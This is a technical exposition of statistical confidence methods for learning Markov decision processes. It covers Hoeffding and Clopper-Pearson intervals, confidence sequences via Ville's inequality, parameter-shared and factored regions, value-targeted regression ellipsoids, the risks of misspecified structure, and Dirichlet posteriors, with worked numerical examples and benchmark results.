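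Programs usually divide δ equally among all transitions in the model. The shared example has three, so δ′ is 0.1/3. After ten observed transitions, Hoeffding's interval for the third state runs from 0.048 to 0.952, and Clopper-Pearson's from 0.170 to 0.830. After 1,000, Hoeffding's runs from 0.455 to 0.545, and Clopper-Pearson's from 0.466 to 0.534. The Weissman ball for a single pair gave lower bounds of 0.03 after ten transitions and 0.45 after 1,000. Clopper-Pearson, the exact method, helps most with rare events. If a state has never appeared in 1,000 transitions, Hoeffding's upper limit for it is 0.045 and Clopper-Pearson's is 0.004.

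*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, or a corrected version of the Wilson interval, over the Hoeffding interval. All three have at least their stated coverage for every true probability, unlike several popular alternatives, including the textbook "frequency plus or minus a multiple of the standard error".

They also divide the error budget among fewer intervals. A state-action pair with one possible next state needs no interval, and a pair with two needs only one, because an interval for one probability fixes the other. Inside a closed group of states that can all reach one another, the exact probabilities don't affect the answer, so the program can ignore them and use the budget for the ways out of the group. Together these changes cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in their experiments.

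Both intervals are still used for fixed data sets, where inference runs only once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's to decide which actions a learned policy may take. An action stays available only if the agent can still reach a target safely with high enough probability in the worst model within the intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson intervals to determine whether different actions would have changed an outcome. It proves that if the interval model contains the true process with a given probability, the counterfactual model derived from it contains the true counterfactual model with at least that probability.

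### Spending the whole budget in every round

These intervals, like Weissman's inequality, require the number of samples to be fixed in advance. A program that samples until its answer looks precise violates this condition.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and recomputes a 90% Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of heads after every toss. The interval excludes 0.5 after five tosses if all five agree, which has probability 6.25%, and after eight tosses if at least seven agree. The chance that at least one interval has been wrong is therefore 26/256, or 10.2%, by the eighth toss, which already exceeds the permitted 10%. By the eleventh toss it is 12.6%.

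It keeps rising to 100%, because of the law of the iterated logarithm. If an event has probability p, its observed frequency strays from p by almost

√( 2p(1 − p) ln ln n / n )

infinitely often, both upwards and downwards. The half-width of an ordinary interval is a constant divided by √n. Since ln ln n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the frequency must eventually stray further than the interval reaches.

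*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) found that six earlier papers on statistical model checking allow the full failure probability δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs of correctness. Two of the six share an author with the 2026 paper. Ashok and colleagues had avoided the mistake in their written method by allowing a failure probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the next and so on, but their code had a bug and did not divide δ properly.

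Kueffner and colleagues give an example with four states. From the start state, one action leads to a middle state with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. From the middle state, another action always leads to the goal, so the true probability of reaching the goal is p. Suppose the program keeps trying the first action but restarts whenever it reaches the middle state. It then has no data on the last step, whose interval stays at [0, 1]. If the interval for the first step is [L, U], the interval for reaching the goal is [L × 0, U × 1] = [0, U], which has width U. Let the required precision ε equal p. The program stops as soon as U is below p, which is exactly when its interval excludes p. By the law of the iterated logarithm, this is certain to happen, so the reported interval is always wrong, even though the interval in any given round is right with probability at least 1 − δ.

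The example is contrived because ε has to match an unknown probability. A program given the graph would also detect that the last step has only one outcome, but adding a tiny chance of failure to that step would remove this objection.

Kueffner and colleagues report finding no existing program based on Hoeffding's bound that fails reliably, because the bound is so loose. With p = 1/2 and δ′ = 0.1, the fluctuations in the law outgrow Hoeffding's interval only after about 485 million samples. With p = 0.1, the number of samples has more than 1,700 digits. Chance can cause a failure much earlier, but the data also have less influence on when the program stops, because the width of a Hoeffding interval does not depend on the counts unless the interval reaches 0 or 1. Most of the published results are therefore probably right. But replacing Hoeffding's interval with a tighter one to save samples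 would remove the slack that was hiding the error. Clopper-Pearson is the obvious replacement, and Kueffner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis showing that it fails for some settings when sampling stops at a chosen width.

### Spreading the budget over a grid

The simplest fix is UCRL2's union bound over sample sizes. The program chooses a grid of sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < n₃ … in advance and allows the interval at nᵢ a failure probability of δ′/h(i), where the fractions 1/h(i) sum to at most 1. It can also intersect the intervals from all sample sizes reached so far.

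How well this works depends on how fast the budget runs down compared with how fast the grid spreads out. Take "exponential" spending, where h(i) = 2ⁱ, and a check after every 100 samples. At the ith check, Hoeffding's half-width is

√( (ln(2/δ′) + i ln 2) / (200 i) ).

Both the numerator and the denominator grow in proportion to i, so the half-width never falls below √(ln 2/200), or 0.059, however long the program runs. Each new batch of 100 samples provides only enough evidence to offset the halving of the budget. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the half-width has a positive lower bound whenever the interval shrinks at the usual rate and the grid is evenly spaced.

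Ashok and colleagues halved the budget each round but used an even grid in their experiments, with 10,000 simulations per round. If a pair comes up once per simulation, the limit on its half-width is only about 0.006. The limit is ten times larger if the pair comes up once every 100 simulations.

The half-width keeps shrinking if the program uses a slower spending schedule or spaces its checks further and further apart. With "squared" spending, where h(i) is i² times π²/6, the budget term grows only like 2 ln i. After 1,000 checks, or 100,000 samples, the half-width is 0.009 for δ′ = 0.1, compared with 0.059 for exponential spending. Alternatively, the program can double the sample size between checks. Starting from 100 samples, the tenth doubling reaches 102,400, where the half-width is 0.0070 with exponential spending and 0.0063 with squared spending. But new data change nothing during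 the long gaps between checks, and a program that just misses its target precision has to double its data before it can try again.

### Confidence sequences and Ville's inequality

Treating each check as a separate risk is wasteful, because the frequency after 1,001 samples is almost the same as after 1,000. Confidence sequences use this similarity to give an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ′ all of them are correct. According to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), they differ from ordinary intervals in that "for all t" is inside the probability statement.

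Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that a sequence of intervals all contain the truth with at least the stated probability if and only if the interval at the time of stopping does so under every stopping rule. The first direction is immediate. The converse follows from the rule that stops as soon as an interval excludes the truth. If even that rule seldom ends in a wrong interval, wrong intervals seldom occur at all. The idea of a confidence sequence dates from the 1960s. Howard and colleagues were motivated by online experiments, where companies watch results arrive and stop when the results look favorable.

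Many confidence sequences rely on Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money, cannot go into debt, and makes only fair bets, meaning that the expected fortune after each bet equals the fortune before it. The probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ′ is then at most δ′. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ′, the expected fortune is still 1. The cases in which the gambler stops contribute at least 1/δ′ times their probability to that expectation, so their probability is at most δ′. Because the inequality covers the whole game, there is no need for a union bound over time.

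Howard and colleagues use it to derive several formulas. For the frequency of a yes-or-no event, the simplest has the half-width

0.85 √( (ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ′)) / n ).

It comes from dividing time into periods of growing length, giving each period a share of the budget, and applying Ville's inequality within each period. The ln ln term is the smallest that the law of the iterated logarithm permits. For the third state in the shared example, the half-width after 1,000 transitions is 0.067, compared with 0.045 for Hoeffding's interval at a single look and 0.096 for spreading the budget over every sample size with squared spending. The best of their sequences is at most twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

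### Betting against a probability

A more direct use of Ville's inequality tests each candidate value q for a transition probability and throws out those that the data have discredited. Imagine a gambler who bets against q. Before each transition the gambler predicts the probability of a hit, using only earlier data. After the transition, the fortune is multiplied by

(predicted probability of what happened) / (probability of what happened according to q).

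If q is the true probability and the prediction was u, the expected multiplier is q × u/q + (1 − q) × (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1. The bet is therefore fair, which makes the fortune a test martingale, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a δ′ chance of ever exceeding 1/δ′. If it does exceed 1/δ′, the program discards q. The values that remain form a confidence sequence.

Any method of prediction is valid, though good predictions discard wrong values sooner. One choice starts from a uniform distribution over possible probabilities and predicts (hits + 1)/(tries + 2). The product then simplifies, and the fortune after k hits in n tries is

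1 / ( (n + 1) × the binomial probability of exactly k hits in n tries under q ).

The program discards q once the binomial probability of the observed count falls below δ′/(n + 1). The remaining values always form an interval, and the program finds its ends by bisection. If a coin has come up heads every time, this test rules out fairness at the 90% level on the seventh toss, when the fortune is 2⁷/8 = 16. Clopper-Pearson would rule it out on the fifth toss, but that result is valid only if we had planned in advance to check at that toss. In the shared example, the test's lower bound on the third state's probability is 0.118 after ten transitions and 0.443 after 1,000.

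### Testing the whole next-state distribution

With separate intervals, the budget must be split among the next states, and the opponent can push many probabilities to their limits at once even when the data make that combination very unlikely. Kueffner and colleagues therefore bet against a whole distribution Q. The gambler predicts a probability for every next state, and each transition multiplies the fortune by the predicted probability of the state that occurred, divided by that state's probability under Q. The bet is again fair if Q is true, and the set keeps every Q against which the fortune has not exceeded 1/δ, where δ is the budget for the whole state-action pair.

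The result is a closed, convex Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies, like KL-UCRL's. Its radius depends on how well the predictions have done so far. If the gambler starts from a uniform distribution over all three-state distributions, the radius in the shared example is 8.4/n after 1,000 transitions, compared with about 31/n for KL-UCRL.

The program does not need to list the set. It needs only the lowest and highest expected value of the next state, which is the sum in the Bellman equation. If state r has occurred kᵣ times and has value V(r), the distribution that gives the lowest expected value assigns it a probability proportional to

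kᵣ / (η + V(r)),

so the valuable states lose probability and the others gain it. The single number η controls how far the distribution moves from the frequencies, and bisection finds the point at which it reaches the edge of the set. (If some possible states have never occurred, the opponent can also move probability to the worst of them.)

| Method | Lower bound on third state, 10 transitions | Same, 1,000 transitions | Valid at every sample size? |
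|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one look | 0.048 | 0.455 | No |
| Clopper-Pearson, one look | 0.170 | 0.466 | No |
| Hoeffding, squared spending at every size | 0 | 0.404 | Yes |
| Howard and colleagues' formula | 0 | 0.433 | Yes |
| Test of one probability | 0.118 | 0.443 | Yes |
| Test of the whole distribution | 0.128 | 0.435 | Yes |

The test of the whole distribution has no clear advantage with three next states, but it does better when there are many. Suppose a pair leads to 50 equally likely states whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the program has 100,000 samples. Separate tests with a shared budget allow the expected value to fall about 0.029 below its estimate, while the test of the whole distribution allows about 0.018.

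### How many samples the repairs save

A program that works in rounds first divides its allowed error probability δ over rounds and then over transitions. Kueffner and colleagues reverse the order by giving each state-action pair a fixed share of δ and its own confidence sequence, which is updated only when the simulation visits that pair. The bounds stay valid after every sample, so the program can update its values immediately and direct the next simulation towards actions that still look best.

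The experiments compared 20 methods on 15 benchmark models with between 62 and about 345,000 states. Each run had a limit of 120 seconds, and the number of samples was averaged over ten repeats. A method's score is the ratio of the samples it needed to those the best method needed on the same model, averaged geometrically over the models. A run that timed out counted as twice the worst result.

The test of the whole distribution scored 1.3, or 1.1 without the one model on which it timed out. The two tests of single probabilities both scored 1.5. The best method that still worked in rounds used Clopper-Pearson intervals and squared spending, and it scored 5.9. Kueffner and colleagues' reimplementation of Ashok and colleagues' algorithm, with the bug corrected, came last at 50.

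The headline figure of 50 times fewer samples compares that algorithm with whichever method did best on each model. The factor is about 38 when the comparison is with the test of the whole distribution alone. Some of the difference does not come from confidence sequences, because a more careful choice of intervals and allocation of error probability reduces the factor from 50 to 5.9 for a program that works in rounds. The reimplemented algorithm also checks its bounds far less often, which probably makes it need more samples on easy models.

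Kueffner and colleagues also tested the methods on single distributions with 2 to 50 next states, giving each method 100,000 samples. The test of the whole distribution was always among the most precise. It was sometimes more precise than even Clopper-Pearson intervals that used all of the allowed error probability at a single sample size, because those intervals still have to cover each next state separately.

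### What must be known about the support

All of these scores assume that the support of every pair, meaning the set of possible next states, is known, though the probabilities of those states are not. This assumption would matter little for an agent that discounts the future, but it is essential for the probability of eventually reaching a goal.

A state may lead to the goal with probability β and otherwise back to itself. If β is 0, the process never reaches the goal from this state. If β is one in a trillion, it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. A million samples without an exit are almost equally likely in the two cases, and for any larger number of samples, some smaller β is just as hard to distinguish from 0. No finite amount of data can therefore support a useful interval for the probability of reaching the goal from this state, whatever the statistical method. With a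 discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, however, the state's values in the two cases would differ by about one ten-billionth.

Knowing the support removes the difficulty because the support shows whether the exit exists. If the exit exists, the process will eventually leave, and the exact value of β does not affect the answer.

A program that does not know the support can manage with a number p_min that is no larger than any non-zero transition probability in the process. If some next state has a probability of at least p_min, the chance of missing it in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To push this below δ′, the program needs at least

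n = ln δ′ / ln(1 − p_min)

samples. For p_min = 1/3 and δ′ = 0.1, that is 6 samples. For p_min = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.001 it is 688, and for p_min = 0.000001 it is 6.9 million.

Kueffner and colleagues describe another way to use p_min, based on the confidence sequences. The program adds up the lower bounds for all the next states it has seen. Once the total exceeds 1 − p_min, less than p_min of the probability remains, so there can be no other next state. The program can use half its error budget to find the support of every pair this way and the other half to estimate the probabilities. This test can need much more data than the simple count. In the shared example, the one-look Hoeffding lower bounds after 1,000 transitions add up to 0.864, which is too low to rule out a fourth state with probability 0.1, even though the chance of missing such a state 1,000 times in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁶.

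Whether p_min or the support is easier to know depends on the system. Chemists often have bounds on reaction rates, which give a minimum probability. For a machine with an unknown error rate, an engineer may know every way it can fail but not how rare each failure is. Lally and colleagues assume both a known support and a minimum probability. They raise the lower end of each interval to at least 0.01, or 0.0001 in a model of sepsis treatment, because their method requires observed transitions to have positive probability. If a possible transition is rarer than that, its interval excludes the true value, and more data will not correct the error.

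The experiments by Ashok and colleagues give an idea of how much it helps to know the support. They ran their program for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems. Given the number of next states for each state-action pair, the program produced a final interval narrower than 0.1 on all 16. Given only p_min, it did so on 6, and on 5 others the interval still ran from 0 to 1. The bug in how the code divided δ probably makes both sets of intervals somewhat too narrow.

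## Regions over parameters shared between transitions

All the sets described so far learn about a state-action pair only from visits to that pair. This wastes data when one unknown quantity affects many transitions. If a rover tries its radio ten times at each of 1,000 positions, it has 10,000 observations of the same radio, but the separate interval for each position uses only ten of them. For a pair the rover has never visited, the interval runs from 0 to 1. If every route to the goal passes through such a pair, the opponent can make the plan fail there, so the robust value is 0.

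An agent can do better if it knows how the transitions are related. In a parametric Markov decision process, each transition probability is a known formula in a few unknown parameters, such as the reliability of a radio channel. The agent then needs a region of plausible parameter values, and every transition can help narrow it.

### Parameter tying

In the simplest case, called parameter tying, several transitions have the same formula. Their observations are repeated trials of one event, so the agent can add up the counts and compute a single interval for all of them.

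Suppose that 100 state-action pairs share the unknown distribution of the three-state example, and that each has its own record of ten transitions with counts (3, 2, 5). An agent that learns them separately divides δ = 0.1 among 300 intervals, and its Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the third state's probability is 0.061. An agent that ties them pools 1,000 transitions and needs only three intervals, so its lower bound is 0.466. Most of the gain comes from the larger counts, since 1,000 transitions would give about 0.44 even with δ divided among 300 intervals.

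### Intersecting the constraints

Tying does not help when transitions have different formulas that share parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues address this case, using the example of a rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, a transmission succeeds with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and vary by position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown and the same everywhere.

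The agent starts with an ordinary confidence interval [l, u] for each formula it has data on. Each interval becomes a constraint on the parameters:

l ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u.

With two parameters, each constraint is a strip between two parallel lines, and the region of plausible parameters is the polygon where all the strips overlap.

For example, suppose the interval is [0.6, 0.7] at a position with weights (0.5, 0.5) and [0.7, 0.8] at a position with weights (0.8, 0.2). The rover has never visited a third position, which has weights (0.2, 0.8). The success probability there is

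0.2θ₁ + 0.8θ₂ = 2 × (0.5θ₁ + 0.5θ₂) − (0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂),

which is twice the first probability minus the second. It must therefore lie between 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7. Separate intervals would allow anything from 0 to 1.

The intersection can also narrow intervals that the agent already has. If one transition has probability θ, another has probability 1 − θ, and the agent's interval for each is [0.4, 0.7], then θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

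Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the region contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the total error probability allowed across the intervals. The true parameters satisfy every constraint exactly when every interval contains its true probability, so intersecting the constraints does not increase the error probability. The set of transition models that the region generates therefore contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and the lower bound on value follows as before.

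The theorem works with any intervals that hold simultaneously. In some of the paper's experiments, the agent uses earlier results to decide where to sample next, so it would need intervals that stay valid at every sample size, such as confidence sequences.

### Planning without rectangularity

Shared parameters make the set non-rectangular, because a choice of θ₁ and θ₂ at one position fixes the success probabilities at all the others. Suppose a plan needs one successful transmission at the second position and another at the unvisited one. The lowest success probabilities at these positions are 0.7 and 0.4 respectively, but the unvisited position reaches 0.4 only when the second is at 0.8. If the same reliabilities must apply at both positions, the plan's lowest chance of success is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A rectangular set would allow 0.7 and 0.4 together, lowering the bound to 0.28.

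Because planning over such linked sets is NP-hard in general, Schnitzer and colleagues enclose the set in larger rectangular sets. In the tightest of these, the opponent chooses a separate point in the parameter region for each state-action pair. If the transition probabilities are linear in the parameters, each iteration of the robust Bellman equation requires one linear program per pair. The constraints don't change between iterations, so the solver can start from its previous solution.

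Another method takes less computation and does most of it before planning starts. For each distinct formula, two linear programs find its lowest and highest values over the region, which become the ends of an interval. The result is an ordinary interval model whose intervals reflect data from the whole environment. It is looser because the opponent can also choose the probabilities of a state-action pair's next states without regard to the parameters that link them.

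The method that needs the least computation finds a range for each parameter and evaluates the formulas over the resulting box. In the example, θ₁ lies between 0.70 and 0.93 and θ₂ between 0.27 and 0.70. The box does not capture that a high θ₁ requires a fairly low θ₂. At the first position it allows values from 0.48 to 0.82, although the interval obtained directly from the data was 0.6 to 0.7. Intersecting the box's intervals with the original ones removes this extra width.

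All three sets contain every model that the parameter region generates, so they keep its coverage of at least 1 − δ.

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the methods on data from 100,000 simulated trajectories at a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives bounds on the probability that the truly optimal policy succeeds. The rover problem has 1.75 million states, 9.6 million transitions and six unknown parameters. In the aircraft problem, which has about 294,000 states, one aircraft must avoid another.

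| Set | Unvisited position in the example | Largest rover problem | Largest aircraft problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals with tying | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.628 to 0.920 |
| Box around the parameters | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.550 to 0.928 |
| One refined interval per formula | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.599 to 0.635 | 0.754 to 0.850 |
| Separate choice from the region at each pair | 0.40 to 0.70 | timed out after 2 hours | 0.769 to 0.838 |

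The baseline in the first row already uses tying, which reduces the rover's 9.6 million transitions to 1,543 distinct formulas. The improvement in the third row comes from intersecting the constraints, which increased the rover's computation time only from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. Computing the refined intervals becomes slow when there are many formulas. On a game with 185,209 formulas, this computation timed out, while the box still gave bounds of 25.4 to 31.7 on the player's expected winnings, compared with 13 to 110 for tying alone. On another benchmark, the box was far worse than tying, with an upper bound of 5,422 on a cost that tying had bounded by 49.3.

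### Factored models

A factored Markov decision process models an environment whose state has several components, such as the condition of each machine in a network. Given the current state and action, the components' next values are independent, and each depends on only a few of the current values.

Suppose ten machines stand in a ring, and a machine's chance of working at the next step depends only on its own condition and those of its two neighbours. The network has 1,024 states, so a model without this structure has about a million transition probabilities for each action. The factored model has 80, one for each of the eight local situations of each machine. Every observation of a machine in a given local situation contributes to the same count, regardless of the state of the rest of the network.

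Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, learn a separate set for each component's distribution and divide the error budget among the sets. Combining these sets is difficult because the probability of a joint next state is a product of the components' probabilities, and the set of all such products is usually not convex.

Their example can be read as two machines, which will be working at the next step with probabilities p in [0.2, 0.6] and q in [0.1, 0.3]. Multiplying the ends of the intervals gives a range of 0.02 to 0.18 for the probability that both work, and the ranges for the other three outcomes are calculated in the same way. Those ranges allow a distribution with probability 0.18 that both work, 0.14 that only the first works, 0.24 that only the second works, and 0.44 that neither works. But in that distribution the second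 machine works with probability 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42, which is above its limit of 0.3.

The exact worst case is at a corner, where every component's distribution is an extreme point of its own set. This follows because the expected value is linear in each component's distribution when the others are held fixed. Checking all the corners gives the right answer, but their number multiplies with each new component. As a cheaper alternative, the paper uses McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that enclose a product. For instance, (p − 0.2)(q − 0.1) cannot be negative, so

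pq ≥ 0.1p + 0.2q − 0.02.

Three similar inequalities complete the envelope, which can be applied repeatedly to longer products. The 2026 paper uses the same technique where its formulas contain products of parameters. The guarantee still holds because the envelope contains every true product.

On seven benchmarks, the envelopes gave the same robust values as the exact method, to the precision reported. Multiplying interval endpoints gave values 8% to 36% worse. In one aircraft problem, the exact method took 2,536 seconds and the envelopes took 44.

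Learning with the structure also needed less data. In an aircraft problem, Schnitzer and colleagues matched the guaranteed value that learning without it reached after a million trajectories. They used 60,000 trajectories with factored intervals and McCormick envelopes, and 300,000 with factored L1 balls.

### Linear mixtures and regression on values

The rover's region begins with an interval for each formula, which is awkward if there are as many formulas as transitions. Regression avoids the intervals and estimates the parameters directly. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, use it for linear mixture models, in which

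P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁P₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_d P_d(s′ | s, a).

The component models P₁, …, P_d are known, but the d weights are not. The UCRL-VTR algorithm plans optimistically over a confidence set, as UCRL2 does. Each episode has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so values lie between 0 and H.

UCRL-VTR judges a model by how well it predicts the value of the next state, not the next state itself. Suppose the agent is planning with a value function V, takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. It records the value y = V(s′). For each component model it also computes the average it would have predicted,

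xⱼ = Σ Pⱼ(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

If θ₁, …, θ_d are the true weights, the expected value of y is θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. Each transition therefore gives one noisy linear equation in d unknowns, regardless of the number of next states. The agent estimates the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty λ‖θ‖² that keeps the estimate stable when data are scarce.

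UCRL2 needs wide balls partly because its value functions depend on the data. In UCRL-VTR, each V also depends on earlier data, but the agent avoids this problem by fixing V before it sees the transition whose value it records as y. The error in y therefore has mean zero given everything that came before.

### The self-normalised ellipsoid

After t transitions, the agent forms the d × d matrix M = λI + Σ xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the sum is over the recorded vectors x. With θ̂ as the estimate, the confidence set for the weights is

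(θ − θ̂)ᵀ M (θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where β = (H/2) √( 2 ln(1/δ) + ln(det M / λᵈ) ) + m√λ

and m is a known limit on the length of the true weight vector. This set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions the data have tested often and wide in the others. The bound behind it is called self-normalised because it measures the error against M, which comes from the same data.

The proof extends the betting argument for confidence sequences. It assigns each direction in parameter space a gambler who bets that the regression errors will lean that way. Under the true weights, no gambler's expected fortune grows. The same holds for the average of the fortunes over a bell-shaped distribution of directions, so Ville's inequality applies to that average. Working out when the average stays below 1/δ gives the formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoids therefore contain the true weights at every sample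 size simultaneously, however the agent chooses its actions.

The number of states does not appear in β. The only term that grows with the data is the logarithm of the determinant, which is at most d ln(1 + tL²/(dλ)) if no vector x is longer than L. The radius thus grows roughly as √d, whereas the radius of an L1 ball grows with the square root of the number of next states. The ellipsoid also bounds the expected value of any new value function. If x is the new vector of predicted averages, the estimate is off by at most β√(xᵀM⁻¹x), simultaneously for all x.

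UCRL-VTR's regret over T steps is at most of order d√(H³T), ignoring logarithms, with no dependence on the number of states or actions. This advantage disappears if nothing is known about the environment's structure, because every transition probability needs its own weight and d is S²A.

Schnitzer and colleagues adapted the ellipsoid to parametric models by using whether each transition occurred as the regression target, which replaces H/2 in the formula with 1/2. For the rover, with 1,000 transmissions at each of the two visited positions, δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the ellipsoid allows an error of ±0.19 in the success probability at the unvisited position. Intersecting two Hoeffding intervals allows ±0.13, but those intervals are valid only at one planned sample size. With the confidence-sequence formula of Howard and colleagues, the intersection allows ±0.20, so in this example the ellipsoid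 is wider than the Hoeffding intersection mostly because it is valid at every sample size.

In Schnitzer and colleagues' experiments with the refined intervals, the polygon-like regions performed best on almost every benchmark. The exception was the largest aircraft problem, where the ellipsoid gave tighter bounds on the success probability (0.768 to 0.844) than the intersected intervals did (0.754 to 0.850).

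### A poor model that gives a good policy

Regression on values can leave much of the environment unlearned. Ayoub and colleagues demonstrate this on a problem called WideTree. The agent first moves to one of two states, each of which leads to many possible final states. Whatever action it takes next, the reward is 0 from the first state and 1 from the second. UCRL-VTR quickly found the right first move while its model of the last step remained poor. An optimistic agent that estimated next-state frequencies kept exploring the last step and had higher regret.

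If someone later assigns different rewards to the final states, an ellipsoid used as a credal set still contains the true model with the stated probability. But the bounds on value may be very wide, because the old data hardly constrain the weights that matter for the new rewards.

On RiverSwim with three to five states, UCRL-VTR again had lower regret than the optimistic agent that used frequencies. This result depended on optimism, since regression on values did worse than counting frequencies when the agents instead explored by occasionally taking random actions.

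### Using the variance

The factor H/2 in β allows for the largest possible error in a recorded value, but most errors are much smaller. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, 2020) proves a Bernstein version of the self-normalised bound. If the errors never exceed R and have standard deviation at most σ, the main part of the radius falls from R√d to σ√d + R, ignoring logarithms. In an episode, R is about H, while the variance of the next state's value averages about H per step, so σ is about √H.

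The variance differs between transitions, and using a single upper limit would lose the improvement. Zhou and colleagues therefore estimate the variance for each transition and give noisier observations less weight in the regression. Their regret bound is of order dH√T, which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors and is smaller than UCRL-VTR's by a factor of √H.

The new inequality improves the rate, but its constants are large. With H = 100, ten parameters, a million transitions, δ = 0.1, λ = 1, σ = 10 and feature vectors of norm at most 100, it gives a radius of about 19,000 before any reweighting, whereas the old inequality gives about 730. It is therefore worth computing both to get a numerical bound on value.

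Later papers refine this approach. *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2022) improves the weights, and a 2023 algorithm called UCRL-AVE adapts to the variance without being given it in advance. *Efficient Variance-Aware Reinforcement Learning in Time-Inhomogeneous Linear MDPs* (2026) reports that UCRL-AVE's regret is of order d√Var + d² when the total reward per episode is at most 1, where Var measures the randomness of the transitions. Under this bound, regret almost stops growing in a nearly deterministic environment.

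*Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (Boudart, Gaillard and Rudi, 2026) gives a variance-dependent regret bound and a matching lower bound for a non-linear family. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) studies linear mixtures in which an adversary sets the rewards. Its confidence set contains the true model in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, but its regret bound again depends on the number of states.

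### When the structure is wrong

A region over shared parameters needs an assumption about how transitions are related, which separate intervals for each transition do not need. Its coverage guarantee holds only if some choice of parameters reproduces the true environment, a form of realizability. If no choice does, the region may exclude the true environment however much data the agent collects.

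Intersecting the constraints can sometimes expose a wrong structure, because the resulting parameter region may be empty. If the structure is right, the region is empty with probability at most δ. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the model at significance level δ and fall back on the original intervals. But a nonempty region doesn't confirm the structure.

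Suppose the agent believes that two transitions have probabilities θ and 1 − θ, when they are actually 0.5 and 0.4. It collects 500 observations of each and computes Hoeffding intervals with a total budget of δ = 0.1. For simplicity, let the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The first interval then requires θ to be at most 0.561, and the second requires it to be at least 0.539. The agent concludes that the probabilities are within 0.011 of 0.55 and 0.45, so its set excludes both true values.

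The set starts to exclude the true values at about 185 observations of each transition but becomes empty only at about 738. Between those points, it shrinks faster than the sampling error alone would justify, so an agent that looks only at its width would conclude that learning was going well. Unvisited transitions are even more dangerous. If the second channel works unusually well at the rover's third position, the true success probability there might be 0.9, but the region will allow only values between 0.4 and 0.7 until the rover collects enough data there to produce a contradiction.

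Errors are even harder to notice with tying. If the agent wrongly gives two transitions the same formula, it adds their counts together before computing an interval, so the interval doesn't show the disagreement between them. Comparing the separate counts before pooling them would reveal it.

The ellipsoid on its own cannot become empty, because it always contains the regression estimate. In the example with θ and 1 − θ, regression gives θ = 0.55, the best compromise. After 10,000 observations of each transition, the ellipsoid covers θ from 0.534 to 0.566, and more data only shrink it around the wrong value. The agent would need a separate test of whether the regression errors are larger than chance would explain.

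If the agent knows that the structure is accurate to within some ε for every probability, it can preserve the guarantee by relaxing each constraint to l − ε ≤ v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ ≤ u + ε and then widening every probability range it derives from the region by another ε at each end. The ranges then contain the true probabilities whenever the original intervals do. In the example, ε = 0.05 is enough. Ayoub and colleagues note that a larger β can similarly extend their regret bound to models that are only approximately right, but they leave the details to future work. The extra width does not shrink with more data, and the agent has to get ε from a source other than the region.

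## Bayesian credible regions, and sets that need not contain the truth

An agent may know something about its environment without being able to write down a formula for each transition. It can express this knowledge as a prior, update the prior on the data, and build its credal set from the posterior. Petrik and Russell construct two kinds of set this way. The first contains enough models to reach a stated posterior probability. The second is smaller and may be almost certain to exclude the true model, but it still gives a lower bound on value that holds with the same posterior probability.

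### The Dirichlet posterior

The usual prior over next-state distributions is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter α(s′) for each next state s′, and its density at a distribution p is proportional to the product of p(s′)^(α(s′) − 1) over all next states. If every parameter is 1, the prior is uniform. The agent updates the prior by adding 1 to a state's parameter each time a transition leads to that state.

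In the shared example, the prior has parameters (1, 1, 1) and the counts are (3, 2, 5), so the posterior has parameters (4, 3, 6). Dividing these by their total gives the posterior mean, (0.31, 0.23, 0.46), which is slightly closer to an equal split than the observed frequencies. The marginal posterior of the third state's probability is Beta(6, 7), the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet, and it puts 10% of its mass below 0.288.

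The constructions work with any posterior the agent can sample from. In one of Petrik and Russell's tests, the next state is one of five stock levels, and demand follows a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean. A posterior over the mean determines the probabilities of all five levels, so the prior serves the same purpose as the shared parameters in the previous section.

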